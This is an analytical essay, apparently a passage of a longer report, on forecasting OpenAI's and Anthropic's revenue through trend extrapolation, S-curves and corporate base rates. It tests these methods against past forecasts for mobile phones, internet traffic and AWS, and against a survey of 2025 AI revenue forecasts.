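Combined revenue growth has been much steadier than Anthropic's but less steady than OpenAI's. Part of its acceleration comes from the faster-growing company making up more of the total each year. If OpenAI had grown at exactly 3.4× a year from $2 billion, and Anthropic at exactly 10× a year from $0.1 billion, their combined revenue would have grown 3.7× in the first year, 4.2× in the second and 5.4× in the third.

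Companies growing at different constant rates can't add up to a total that also grows at a constant rate, so the forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. Extending Epoch AI's separate fits for each company from the end of 2025 gives combined revenue of $9.8 trillion at the end of 2028. Fitting a single trend to the combined figures up to the start of 2026 gives growth of 3.8× a year and revenue of $1.6 trillion. Neither forecast is believable, but the sixfold gap between them comes almost entirely from whether the forecaster fits the companies separately or together.

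The total is better for judging demand for AI as a whole. It is less useful to a cloud company with a contract from Anthropic alone, which also has to guess how the two companies will divide the total. Customers switching to or from other sellers can also still change the total, perhaps by a good deal, since You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026.

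### Why growth might slow

Sales of a new product often follow an S-curve. They grow by a roughly constant factor at first, then level off as they approach a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate depends on how much of the ceiling remains:

growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − revenue ÷ ceiling)

The rates here are logarithmic, so growth of 3× a year is written as ln 3, or 1.10. A product whose revenue starts out tripling every year still grows at about 2.7× a year at a tenth of its ceiling, 1.7× at half and 1.1× at nine tenths. Press reports of revenue can be off by about 30%, so the early drop from 3× to 2.7× is almost impossible to detect. A forecaster early in the curve can't tell whether the ceiling is ten times current revenue or a thousand times.

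The customers with the most to gain tend to buy first, which leaves less eager ones for later. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from over 950 to over 11,900, according to Ehsan. Anthropic's revenue grew by about the same multiple. Some of the customers who passed $100,000 were existing ones who spent more, so the figures don't separate new adoption from heavier use. Half of the 500 largest US companies are already in the group, so the number of them in it can at most double.

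Competition can slow revenue growth even when usage is rising fast. If rivals force a developer to halve its prices every year, its customers have to use six times as much each year for revenue to triple. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that growth in its run-rate revenue will slow, possibly sharply.

You and Bye sketch a path on which annual growth falls from 3× to 2×, then 1.5×, then the 1.2–1.3× of today's large technology companies. If each of the slower rates lasted a year, combined revenue of $105 billion would reach about $390 billion after three years. Continued tripling would bring it to $2.8 trillion. Choosing between these paths changes the forecast far more than any refinement to the fitted line would.

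The main reply is that AI has had several adoption curves, with each large gain in capability starting a new one. OpenAI earned only about $28 million in 2022, when GPT-3 was a niche product. After it launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, its run rate passed $1 billion within a year, and growth then slowed to about 3×. The next surge came from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. You and Bye think these crossed a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. On this view, total revenue is the sum of several S-curves, and it can keep rising steeply even though each curve eventually flattens.

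Stacking curves does not produce exponential growth by itself. Suppose developers earn $100 billion and a new use of AI adds $200 billion in a year, tripling revenue. If a different new use adds another $200 billion in each of the next two years, growth falls to 1.7× and then 1.4×. To keep tripling revenue, the next use would have to add $600 billion and the one after it $1.8 trillion. Each gain in capability would have to open a much larger market than the one before. This could happen for a while, since software development is a small part of office work. You and Bye suggest that the next thresholds might be large projects and office work outside coding.

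They frame the main question in terms of progress in the models and diffusion, which is the spread of existing technology to more users. Diffusion slows after a few years. Progress has been steady, and they expect it to continue for at least a few more years. If revenue growth comes mostly from the diffusion of AI in general, it should soon slow. If each new level of capability has its own period of diffusion, revenue growth can last as long as progress does.

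The revenue surges after ChatGPT and Opus 4.5 fit the second account, but they are only two cases, and observers identified both thresholds after seeing the revenue. A far better test would be to name the next threshold in advance and estimate how much revenue it would add.

Even on the less optimistic account, revenue would keep growing for a time after the models stopped improving. You and Bye expect that if combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then stops, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. They give no calculation or date for this. Diffusion alone would have to more than triple revenue, which is plausible given how little most customers spend on AI today.

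### Six years to the size of the world economy

You and Bye also extend the trend until it meets a hard limit. Tripling every year is close to growing tenfold every two years. Starting from $100 billion, that gives $1 trillion after two years, $10 trillion after four and $100 trillion after six, which is about the size of the world economy. A more exact version starts from $105 billion and ends at today's world output of roughly $120 trillion:

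ln(120,000 ÷ 105) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6.4 years

They call this a very naive calculation and do not offer it as a forecast. It shows that either annual tripling ends by the early 2030s or AI transforms the economy, but not which will happen. Any company that kept growing faster than the world economy would eventually overtake it on paper, so the result is interesting only because it would take just six years.

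The calculation gives almost no help in forecasting the next few years. After three more years of tripling, the two companies would earn $2.8 trillion, or 2.4% of today's world output. Because their revenue triples each year, they would be at only a third of the limit a year before reaching it. The size of the world economy therefore does not rule out an extreme forecast for 2028 or 2029, when many compute payments fall due. It does not make such a forecast likely either, because the calculation is consistent with growth slowing at any time.

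World output is also a somewhat looser limit on revenue than it looks. Output counts only the value that each business adds, while a developer's revenue includes money that it passes on to cloud companies and chipmakers, so total sales across the economy can exceed total output.

### How often companies have grown this fast

A base rate is how often comparable companies have achieved a given result. It can correct a forecast that only extends one company's growth so far, because it also counts companies whose fast growth ended.

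In 2025, Epoch AI looked for precedents for OpenAI's revenue projections, excluding growth that came mainly from mergers. It found four US companies in the past fifty years whose revenue rose from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Uber, Google, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Of these, only Google later reached $100 billion.

OpenAI's projection of $100 billion for 2028 assumed yearly growth of 2.3×, 2× and 1.6×. Epoch AI found no US company that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. It found seven that did so in ten years or less:

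| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Tesla, Meta | 7 |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 |
| Walmart | 9 |
| Google | 10 |

Their median growth over these periods was 1.3× a year. These seven companies were exceptional, and a typical company with $10 billion in revenue grows far more slowly. But an average over eight years hides short periods of faster growth. Nvidia went from about $28 billion to more than $100 billion in two years, growing slightly more than 2× in each. Outside the United States, TikTok's owner ByteDance took only five years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion. Six of the seven US companies reached $100 billion in the last fifteen years, so such growth may be becoming more common, partly because the economy is larger.

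Without a complete database, Epoch AI relied largely on answers from AI models, with manual spot checks, so it may have missed some cases. Its search also doesn't show how many companies with $10 billion in revenue never reached $100 billion.

In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan (2026), researchers at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, supply that missing count for US public companies from 1950 to 2024. They started with OpenAI's projection of $145 billion in revenue for 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, which requires growth of 108% a year. For comparison, they took every five-year period that began with a company's sales between $2 billion and $5 billion in 2024 dollars. Across these 18,897 periods, growth averaged 7.0% a year, and no company grew as fast as OpenAI projected.

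OpenAI also projected revenue of $200 billion for 2030, which would require growth of about 73% a year from $13 billion in 2025. Mauboussin and Callahan found no company that grew that fast in almost 3,700 periods that began with sales of $10–15 billion. They also found none in over 16,400 periods when they included all companies with at least $6.5 billion in sales.

They calculate that growth of 108% a year lies about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. They note that sales growth doesn't follow a bell curve, which would make such growth practically impossible. About one company in a thousand grew by 55–60% a year, while a bell curve predicts essentially none. The number of standard deviations therefore makes OpenAI's projection look even less likely than the record of past growth does.

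A count of zero doesn't mean the probability is zero. Mauboussin and Callahan use a common correction, which estimates the chance as 1 ÷ (N + 2), where N is the number of cases. Another correction uses 3 ÷ N, which is roughly the highest chance that is still reasonably plausible after a count of zero. With the 18,897 five-year periods here, both give less than 0.1%. But the periods overlap, because one company can supply periods starting in several different years, and neighboring periods share four of their five years. The periods came from only 2,229 companies, and using that number for N raises the 3 ÷ N figure from 0.02% to 0.13%, which is still very low.

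Mauboussin and Callahan give two reasons to raise the estimate. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and OpenAI's revenue grew by about 250% in 2025, well above the average pace its projection required. They also point out that many users pay nothing.

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong such facts would have to be as evidence. Suppose the chance of reaching $200 billion in 2030 starts at 1 in 3,700. To raise it to 10%, the evidence has to be about 400 times as likely in a world where OpenAI succeeds as in one where it fails. Growth of 250% might be that strong, because large companies that go on to disappoint almost never grow so fast, but there are too few past cases to measure its strength.

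### How long fast growth lasts

Companies' growth rates depend strongly on their size. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) covers the world's 1,000 most valuable public companies from 1950 to 2015 and adjusts for inflation. Companies with sales below $325 million grew more than 45% a year in 11.3% of three-year periods. Companies that started above $50 billion grew that fast in none of their 2,152 three-year periods. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue, annualized, puts it in this largest group.

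Tesla is a useful test of the method. In 2015 its chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to increase sales by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion. Mauboussin and colleagues found that no company of similar size had achieved even 35%. Tesla's revenue grew by about 36% a year over the next nine years, to nearly $100 billion in 2024. Musk's target was too high, as the base rate suggested, but a forecaster who had used the median growth rate for companies of that size, 3.7% a year, would have expected 2024 revenue of about $8 billion.

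Past growth carries some information about future growth. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) counted how many US companies beat the median growth rate several years in a row between 1951 and 1998. If growth were random from year to year, half would beat the median in any one year and 3.1% would beat it five years in a row. For sales growth, 6.3% beat it five years in a row. Among companies that had already beaten the median for three years, 22.8% did so for the next three, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

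Profit growth did not show the same persistence. Only 3.0% of companies beat the median for profit growth five years in a row, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies can keep sales growing by cutting prices or expanding regardless of profit. If a developer has to pay for compute out of its earnings, a sales forecast may therefore be a poor guide to how much it can spend.

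These results are little help in predicting how long a company can keep tripling its revenue. Median sales growth was about 10% a year, so a company whose growth fell from 200% to 15% would still count as persistent. The tests also include only companies that survived the whole period, which makes success look more common than it was.

### Choosing the reference class

A base rate depends on which companies the forecaster treats as comparable, known as the reference class. Several classes could apply to OpenAI:

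| Reference class | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US public companies with sales of $10–15 billion | almost 3,700 periods | none grew 73% a year for five years |
| US public companies with sales of at least $6.5 billion | over 16,400 periods | none grew 73% a year for five years |
| US companies that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in ten years or less | 7 companies | the fastest took seven years |
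| Companies that more than doubled revenue in a year, starting above $10 billion | 3 companies | one doubled again the next year |

The last row comes from another search by Epoch AI, and its three companies are Nvidia, Gilead Sciences and Cheniere Energy. Gilead's revenue jumped from $11 billion to $25 billion when it launched a hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere's doubled when gas prices spiked. Both companies' revenue then leveled off and fell over the next two years, while Nvidia's doubled a second time.

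The thousands of periods in the large classes come mostly from established companies in slow-growing industries, which were never likely to double their revenue in a year. OpenAI differs from them in its growth, which is what the forecast is about. The class of three companies matches OpenAI's growth, but three cases are too few to give a reliable percentage, and none of the companies sold a product much like ChatGPT. The apparent chance of continued rapid growth is less than one in a thousand using the large classes and roughly one in three using the class of three.

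Mauboussin and colleagues recommend a reference class large enough to be statistically useful but similar enough to be relevant. No such class exists for AI developers. The closest comparisons are OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, and Anthropic has already grown faster than anything in the historical record. It booked $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, seven times its revenue for all of 2025. The old base rates still have some use, because Anthropic is now much larger and such fast growth has been even rarer among companies of its present size. But the lack of a precedent in the historical record should carry less weight than it did in 2025.

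### Blending a trend with a base rate

Mauboussin and colleagues give a formula for combining the two:

forecast growth = typical growth + r × (observed growth − typical growth)

Typical growth comes from the reference class. When the weight r is 0, the forecast uses only typical growth, and when r is 1, it uses only the company's own record. They estimate r from the correlation between companies' growth in one period and the next. For sales, the correlation is 0.30 for one-year periods, 0.17 for three-year periods and 0.19 for five-year periods. They conclude that forecasts of three years or more should give most of the weight to the median for the class.

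Suppose a developer has $100 billion in revenue and has tripled it in each of the past three years. In the class that starts above $50 billion, median growth over three years is 1.5% a year. With r = 0.17 the forecast is:

1.5% + 0.17 × (200% − 1.5%) ≈ 35% a year

Revenue would then reach about $247 billion in three years. Because growth compounds, it is more natural to blend the logarithms, and the trend is also a line through logarithms. That gives growth of 22% a year and revenue of $182 billion in three years. The next table shows the logarithmic blend with other weights.

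| Weight on the trend (r) | Growth per year | Revenue after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | $105 billion |
| 0.17 | 22% | $182 billion |
| 0.5 | 75% | $531 billion |
| 0.75 | 129% | $1.2 trillion |
| 1 | 200% | $2.7 trillion |

The historical correlation is a weak guide to the right weight here. Mauboussin and colleagues calculated it after capping the highest and lowest 2% of growth rates, and hardly any company of this size had ever tripled its revenue. Nobody has measured how quickly such rapid growth fades. A forecaster who uses 0.17 assumes that it fades as it does in ordinary large companies, while one who uses 0.75 assumes that it fades more slowly in AI developers.

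The formula can also be used to work out how much weight a company's own forecast puts on the trend. To earn $190–200 billion in 2028, Anthropic needs to grow about 1.7× a year from its October 2026 run rate of $81 billion. That implies a weight of only 0.2 if observed growth is the 12× of the past year, or 0.6 if it is the annualized 2.4× of the three months to October. The forecast therefore looks cautious compared with growth over the past year, but fairly bold compared with growth over those three months.

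## What forecasters got wrong about mobile phones, the internet and the cloud

Forecasters applied both methods to mobile phones, internet traffic and cloud computing, and enough time has passed to compare their forecasts with the outcomes. Most of the well-known forecasts for mobile phones and the cloud were too low, but the best-known forecast for internet traffic was far too high.

### Mobile phone subscribers

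The most famous miss is a forecast that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. It had 109.5 million that December, about 120 times as many, according to the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives the usual account, in which the consultancy McKinsey made the forecast in 1980 for AT&T, which then ran most of the US telephone system.

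Older accounts give the same number but disagree about who produced it. The earliest, the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion*, dates from August 1993, more than a decade after the forecast. It reports that an unnamed consultant's study had apparently persuaded AT&T's executives to play down the technology. A year or two later Sheth and Sisodia, two business school professors, credited the figure to AT&T's Bell Labs. A company history, WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, says the entrepreneur Craig McCaw found the figure in 1981 in a document AT&T had filed with the FCC. These accounts make it fairly likely that AT&T had such a forecast by 1981, though all of them are secondhand. The evidence that McKinsey produced it is much weaker, because neither account from the 1990s names the firm.

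A similar forecast from the same period is better documented. In November 1980 the magazine Electronic Business printed Motorola's projection of 207,399 phones in ten large US markets in 2000. Time's *Shocker* reproduces the projection. It is unclear whether the figure refers to subscribers, yearly sales or total sales. If it refers to subscribers, and those ten markets had only a fifth of the country's subscribers in 2000, the projection was about 100 times too low.

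According to RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999), many early forecasters worked from the top down. They assumed that 1% or 2% of people would subscribe, and many concluded that there would be fewer than a million subscribers by 1990. The industry passed a million less than four years after its launch in October 1983. AT&T's figure implied that about 0.3% of Americans would have a mobile phone in 2000.

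Forecasters chose such low percentages because they assumed the market was the existing one for car phones, which were expensive and used mostly by businesses. American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025) describes an FCC commissioner who called mobile phones a status symbol and worried that every family might come to think it needed one in its car. Past sales understated demand because the old radio systems had so few channels that most could serve no more than 250 customers, and waiting lists formed wherever AT&T introduced the service.

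Costs also fell much further than forecasters expected. Time magazine points to economies of scale and to the breakup of AT&T, which increased competition. In 1988 businesses bought 71% of US mobile phones, but by 1994 slightly more buyers were getting them for personal use than for business.

Forecasts made after ten years of sales were still too low. The next table includes one by the consultancy Arthur D. Little (1992) for North America and one that RCR Wireless attributes to analysts in 1993. Most of the outcomes come from the FCC's *Eighth Annual CMRS Competition Report* (2003). The table adds together Arthur D. Little's separate forecasts for cellular phones and a newer digital service, because the FCC counts both.

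| Forecast | Predicted | Actual (US) | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, by 1981, for 2000 | 0.9 million | 109.5 million | 122 |
| Arthur D. Little, 1992, for 1995 | 15.2 million | 34 million | 2.2 |
| Arthur D. Little, 1992, for 1998 | 30.7 million | 69 million | 2.2 |
| Arthur D. Little, 1992, for 2002 | 47.1 million | 142 million | 3.0 |
| Analysts, 1993, for 1997 | 25 million | 55 million | 2.2 |

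Arthur D. Little also expected pagers and two kinds of short-range phone to sell well, and forecast 94 million wireless devices in total for 2002. The actual number was only 1.5 times that. Much of the firm's error came from splitting demand among five products when one of them would replace most of the others.

Extending the trend could have produced a better forecast, but the result depended on which year's growth rate the forecaster used. The United States had 11 million subscribers at the end of 1992, after growth of 32% that year by Sheth and Sisodia's figures. Ten more years of growth at that rate would have produced 177 million subscribers in 2002, about 25% more than the actual number. In 1993, growth rose to 46%, bringing the total to 16 million. Extending that rate would have produced a forecast of about 480 million for 2002, or more than one and a half phones for every American.

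The misses look smaller when measured in revenue. The typical subscriber paid $197 a month in 1985. At that price, the 900,000 subscribers AT&T forecast for 2000 would have brought in $2.1 billion a year. The industry's actual revenue in 2000 was $52.5 billion, so a revenue forecast would have been 25 times too low, whereas the subscriber forecast was 122 times too low. Lower prices attracted many of the customers forecasters had missed, but revenue per subscriber had fallen to about $45 a month.

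McCaw made a fortune using the same forecast that discouraged AT&T. In the early 1980s, cellular licenses cost $4.50 for each person in the area they covered. McCaw used AT&T's data to project cash flows and persuaded bankers that the licenses were worth far more. In 1993 AT&T agreed to pay $12.6 billion for McCaw's company, whose licenses covered 70 million people. That was $180 per person, although the price also included a working network and two million customers. The licenses had been so cheap that even a forecast 120 times too low could justify buying them.

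### Smartphone platforms

By 2009 forecasters expected smartphones to sell in large numbers, but predicting which operating system would lead was harder. In October 2009 Gartner predicted that Symbian, the operating system on most Nokia phones, would still lead in 2012 with 39% of smartphone sales, and that Google's Android would have about 14%. Android took about two thirds of the market in 2012, and Symbian took less than 5%.

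Forecasters had noticed Android's rise by 2011 but expected Microsoft to do well too. In March of that year IDC predicted that Android would have 45% of the market in 2015, Microsoft's Windows Phone 21% and Apple's iOS 15%. Android's actual share was over 80% and Windows Phone's was under 3%. The forecast for iOS was almost exactly right.

The analyst Horace Dediu criticized such forecasts in Asymco's *The pitfall in platform predictions* in April 2011. He found that projections for 2015 and 2016 by IDC, ABI Research and Ovum closely resembled one another and the trends of the time, and that none allowed for a new competitor. Yet two newcomers, iOS and Android, had accounted for most of the change in the market between 2007 and 2010. Dediu concluded that any forecast in which the future resembled the past was invalid.

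He was right about the forecasts but wrong about the cause of their errors. No new platform won a significant share between 2011 and 2016. The forecasters listed the right competitors but misjudged how customers would divide among them. Dediu mentioned the source of the largest error in a footnote, writing that some forecasters had simply replaced Symbian with Windows Phone. Nokia had announced in February 2011 that it would switch to Microsoft's software, and these forecasters assumed that its customers would follow, but many bought Android phones instead.

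A forecaster can't fix this by adding a new competitor to every projection. Dediu's rule would have predicted the upheaval of 2007–2010, but also another in 2011–2016 that never came.

### Internet traffic and the fiber glut

In the late 1990s many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Growth at that rate compounds to:

2^(365 ÷ 100) ≈ 12.6× a year

In the mailing-list exchange *off-topic* (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko traced the claim through a series of documents. A US Department of Commerce white paper of April 1998 gave it as an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic, citing a white paper by the software company Inktomi that credited UUNET. Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, repeated a similar figure for 1999 in a book. Odlyzko wrote in *Internet growth myths* that nobody had produced hard data to support such claims.

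Odlyzko had looked for data himself while working at AT&T Labs. *Internet growth* put actual growth at about 100% a year, so traffic doubled every year instead of every three or four months. Odlyzko still thought this rate was unprecedented and that companies should change how they planned because of it.

The faster growth had been real, but only in 1995 and 1996. The US government's research network, NSFNET, stopped carrying the internet's main traffic in 1995. No public source of data replaced it, and private carriers kept their traffic figures to themselves. According to CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, true growth figures took five years to emerge. So people kept quoting the 1995–96 growth rate after growth had slowed, and had no easy way to check it.

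CAIDA showed that forecasters could have caught the problem with simple arithmetic. Doubling every 90 days multiplies traffic by about 16 million over six years. Even 500 million people using a fast connection around the clock would not have produced that much traffic, and most people then used slow modems for an hour a day. Comparing a revenue forecast with the size of the world economy is the same kind of test. The test worked much better for internet traffic because the claimed growth would have reached the limit within a few years.

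More than a dozen companies built expensive networks in response to the claim, according to a news story carried by Neowin, *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) estimated how much US long-distance capacity they added. The next table compares that estimate with how much traffic would have grown at each of the two rates.

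| End of 1997 to end of 2001 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Traffic, if it had doubled every 100 days | about 25,000× |
| Potential capacity of long-distance fiber | about 500× |
| Data each fiber could carry | 100× |
| Traffic, if it doubled every year | 16× |
| Miles of fiber | 5× |

Companies laid only five times as much fiber, which would have been too little for 16 times the traffic if each fiber's capacity had stayed the same. The glut arose because engineers also learned to send 100 times as much data through each fiber by using many colors of light at once. The builders overestimated how fast demand would grow and underestimated how much each fiber would carry. If traffic had really doubled every 100 days, even the 500-fold increase in capacity would have fallen far short.

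On these figures, capacity grew about 30 times more than traffic. If the two were in balance at the end of 1997 and nobody added more capacity, traffic that doubled every year would take another five years to catch up. Odlyzko expected the excess to take a long time to absorb. He found smaller excesses in optical and routing equipment, where older products also became obsolete quickly.

Competition probably made the overbuilding worse. If a dozen companies each plan for a fifth of a growing market, they build more than twice what the market needs, even when they all forecast its size correctly.

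### Amazon Web Services

Amazon started renting out computing power through Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2006 but did not report the unit's revenue until April 2015, so analysts had to estimate it. In August 2010 Brian Pitz and Brian Fitzgerald of UBS estimated that AWS's revenue would be $500 million that year, $750 million in 2011 and $2.54 billion in 2014, according to Om.co's *How Big is Amazon's Cloud Computing Business?*. Information Age's *Amazon Web Services worth $650m in 2010* reports a Citigroup estimate of $650 million for 2010, which is 30% higher than UBS's.

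The UBS forecast soon looked too low. Fortune's *What will happen to Amazon's massive cloud business* (2012) puts AWS revenue for 2011 at $1.2 billion, 60% above what UBS had predicted a year earlier, though this was also an outside estimate. The first figures Amazon published showed revenue of $1.57 billion for the first quarter of 2015, up 49% from a year earlier (Fortune, 2015). Revenue for all of 2014 was about $4.6 billion, 1.8 times the UBS forecast.

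An extrapolation from the same period missed by almost as much in the other direction. Cloudscaling's *AMZN Other Revenue in 2011*, a post on a cloud software company's blog, assumed that growth of roughly 100% a year would continue. Doubling 2010's $500 million each year gives $1 billion for 2011, which is closer to the later estimate than UBS's $750 million, and $8 billion for 2014, which is 1.7 times the actual figure.

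UBS also estimated the market for such services at $5–6 billion in 2010 and $15–20 billion in 2014, according to GamesBeat's *Amazon Web Services sees $500M revenues, partly due to social games*. The market forecast seems to have been much more accurate than the one for AWS. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, later put 2014 spending on cloud infrastructure at a little over $16 billion, though its definition may differ somewhat from UBS's. Most of UBS's error on AWS therefore came from underestimating its market share, which UBS had put at 13–17% and which was nearly 30% on Synergy's figure.

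Other forecasters underestimated the market itself. *Don't look now, but AWS might be a billion-dollar biz* (2011) cites a prediction by the research firm In-Stat that renting out basic computing infrastructure would be a $4 billion market by 2015. In the first quarter of 2015, AWS alone had annualized revenue of $6.3 billion. AWS sold some services, such as databases, that In-Stat may not have counted, but these are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

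Even a correct forecast of AWS's revenue would have been a poor guide to its profit. Revenue rose 49% in the year to early 2015, but operating income rose only 8%, from $245 million to $265 million, so AWS's operating margin fell from about 23% to 17%.

### Four kinds of error

The errors fall into four kinds, and the two forecasting methods differ in how prone they are to each. The table gives a clear example of each kind.

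| Error | Case | Size of the miss | Method most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong market boundary | Mobile phones as a product for business and the rich | 122× too low | Top-down |
| Wrong winner | Windows Phone's share in 2015 | at least 7× too high | Top-down, and trends fitted to one company |
| Wrong growth rate | Internet traffic | 12.6× a year instead of about 2× | Trend extrapolation |
| Right size at the wrong date | Long-distance fiber | about five years early | Top-down |

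Drawing a market's boundary in the wrong place mostly affects top-down forecasts, because they start by deciding which spending counts. In these cases the forecasters drew the boundary around what people already bought, so their forecasts were too low. Companies that want to attract investors have an incentive to draw it too widely. Extrapolation doesn't need a boundary, and revenue from unexpected customers enters the trend as soon as they start paying. But it can't predict those customers, and in 1980 there were no cellular sales in the United States to extrapolate from.

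Anyone forecasting a single company's figures risks choosing the wrong winner. The assumed market share is explicit in a top-down forecast, so others can dispute it, but a trend fitted to one company carries an implicit assumption that the company will keep gaining or losing share as before. UBS's forecast was much more accurate for the cloud total than for AWS, which gives some support to You and Bye's preference for combined revenue.

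An extrapolation depends almost entirely on its growth rate, so a wrong rate is its main risk and can make the forecast too high or too low. For mobile phones, using the growth rate from 1993 instead of 1992 would have turned a good forecast into one more than three times too high. For the internet, extending the growth that Odlyzko measured would have been about right. The forecasts that failed extended a rate that nobody had checked for several years, although the case is often told as a warning against extrapolation itself. AI revenue forecasters can check their rates more often, because they get new figures every quarter.

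The fourth kind overlaps with the third. If something keeps growing, any forecast that was too high will eventually come true, so "too early" can excuse almost anything. The label is still useful when a forecaster is right about how large a market can become but has little basis for saying when. In 1991, for example, AT&T surveyed over 1,000 people about pocket phones and similar services, and estimated that more than half of US households would be interested once such services had been widely available for ten years. The number of subscribers reached 39% of the population in 2000 and about half in 2002. AT&T's estimate of the market's size was roughly right, and far closer than Arthur D. Little's a year later, but it included no start date for the ten years.

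The fiber companies were early too. They had laid cable that traffic would eventually fill, but their bills came due first.

### How accurate technology forecasts usually are

Famous misses are a biased sample of forecasts. People retell the story of the 900,000 subscribers because the number is absurd, but hardly anyone remembers AT&T's much better survey. *Amazon Web business jumps 40 percent* (Greene, 2014) reported that late in 2014 some analysts expected AWS's revenue for the year to exceed $5 billion. That forecast was too high by less than a tenth, and it is rarely mentioned either. To learn how often forecasts fail, researchers have to collect them without first looking at the results.

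One such study, by the US analysis firm Bryce, began as defense research. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarizes it. The researchers scored past technology forecasts and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, were more accurate than qualitative ones, such as expert judgment. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

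Methods that drew on expert opinion did better on another measure, producing the largest number of forecasts whose events had happened. The two results are compatible if experts are good at judging whether something will happen but less good at judging when. If an expert predicts a technology for 1995 and it arrives in 2005, the event has happened, but a company that invested in time for 1995 has waited ten years for its customers. Timing matters more for forecasts of AI revenue because compute contracts have fixed payment dates, and extrapolation did better on timing in the study.

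The study's result for time horizon applies to forecasts in general and doesn't give a number of years after which expert judgment becomes better than a trend. The AWS trend had lost its advantage after four years, which suggests that extrapolation's advantage can shrink quickly, but the two or three cases above can't establish a rule. "Quantitative" is also a broad category. A top-down forecast uses arithmetic, but its most important inputs are usually judgments.

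Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Fewer than half were both good forecasts and on time. In computers and communication, however, about 80% were correct, a far higher share than in any other field. Steady improvement in electronics probably explains much of this, because it gave experts in those fields a trend to rely on. But Kahn and Wiener were predicting which technologies would exist, and didn't have to say how much customers would pay for them. The forecasters at AT&T and Motorola knew their technology would exist, and were still wrong about its sales by a factor of about 100.

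Studies of extrapolation in business and economics, including a competition published in 1982 that compared methods on 1,001 data series, found almost no gain from sophisticated methods over simple ones. An exception was damping, which shrinks the growth rate a little in each future period.

Damping would have helped with mobile phones. A forecaster who saw 46% growth in 1993 could have assumed that each later year's growth rate, in logarithms, would be 90% of the one before. Growth would then fall to about 41% in 1994 and 36% in 1995, and the forecast for 2002 would be 129 million subscribers instead of 480 million, only 9% below the actual 142 million. However, the 90% is an assumption chosen with knowledge of the outcome. With 80%, the forecast drops to 59 million, less than half the actual number, and the 1993 subscriber figures gave a forecaster little basis for choosing between the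 two.

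## How forecasts of AI revenue have turned out

Forecasts of AI developers' revenue can so far be checked only for 2025 and parts of 2026. Most were too low, as were the forecasts for mobile phones. Anthropic's revenue grew far faster in 2026 than almost anyone had predicted. Forecasters have overestimated OpenAI's revenue more often, and its run rate stopped growing in the autumn of 2026, well below the company's target.

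### The survey on 2025 revenue

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about AI progress in the coming year. In one question, it asked them to forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The median answer was $16 billion, according to Epoch AI, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

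The respondents underestimated revenue by almost half with only a year to go, even though half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts of AI test scores were mostly close.

Part of the problem was the starting figure. Respondents saw run rates of $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, or $4.7 billion in total. But OpenAI's figure dated from August 2024. By December its run rate was around $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was about $0.9 billion, which makes $6.4 billion without xAI. If respondents multiplied the total they saw by a growth factor, the miss splits into two parts:

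30.4 ÷ 16 = (6.4 ÷ 4.7) × (4.75 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.9

The forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated baseline and partly because they underestimated growth. Revenue rose 4.75-fold from the corrected baseline, while the median forecast implied a 3.4-fold rise, so the baseline explains a little under half of the miss. Epoch AI also concludes that the baseline can't explain all of it. Many respondents mentioned growth of 2–3× a year, and even tripling the corrected baseline of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

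Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualized revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and the rest were vague, so this was probably a minor cause.

Respondents also had better information than the baseline, because the survey mentioned OpenAI's September 2024 projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. If OpenAI's run rate grew at a constant rate from $3.6 billion in August 2024, it would have to reach about $20 billion by the end of 2025 to meet that projection. That is more than the median respondent expected from all three companies combined, and close to the $21 billion OpenAI reached.

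Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third overall in the survey, predicted about $17 billion and later reviewed her answer on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for the companies' total revenue for the year, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realized that she must have multiplied the survey's baseline by a growth factor, so her forecast should be compared with the year-end run rate.

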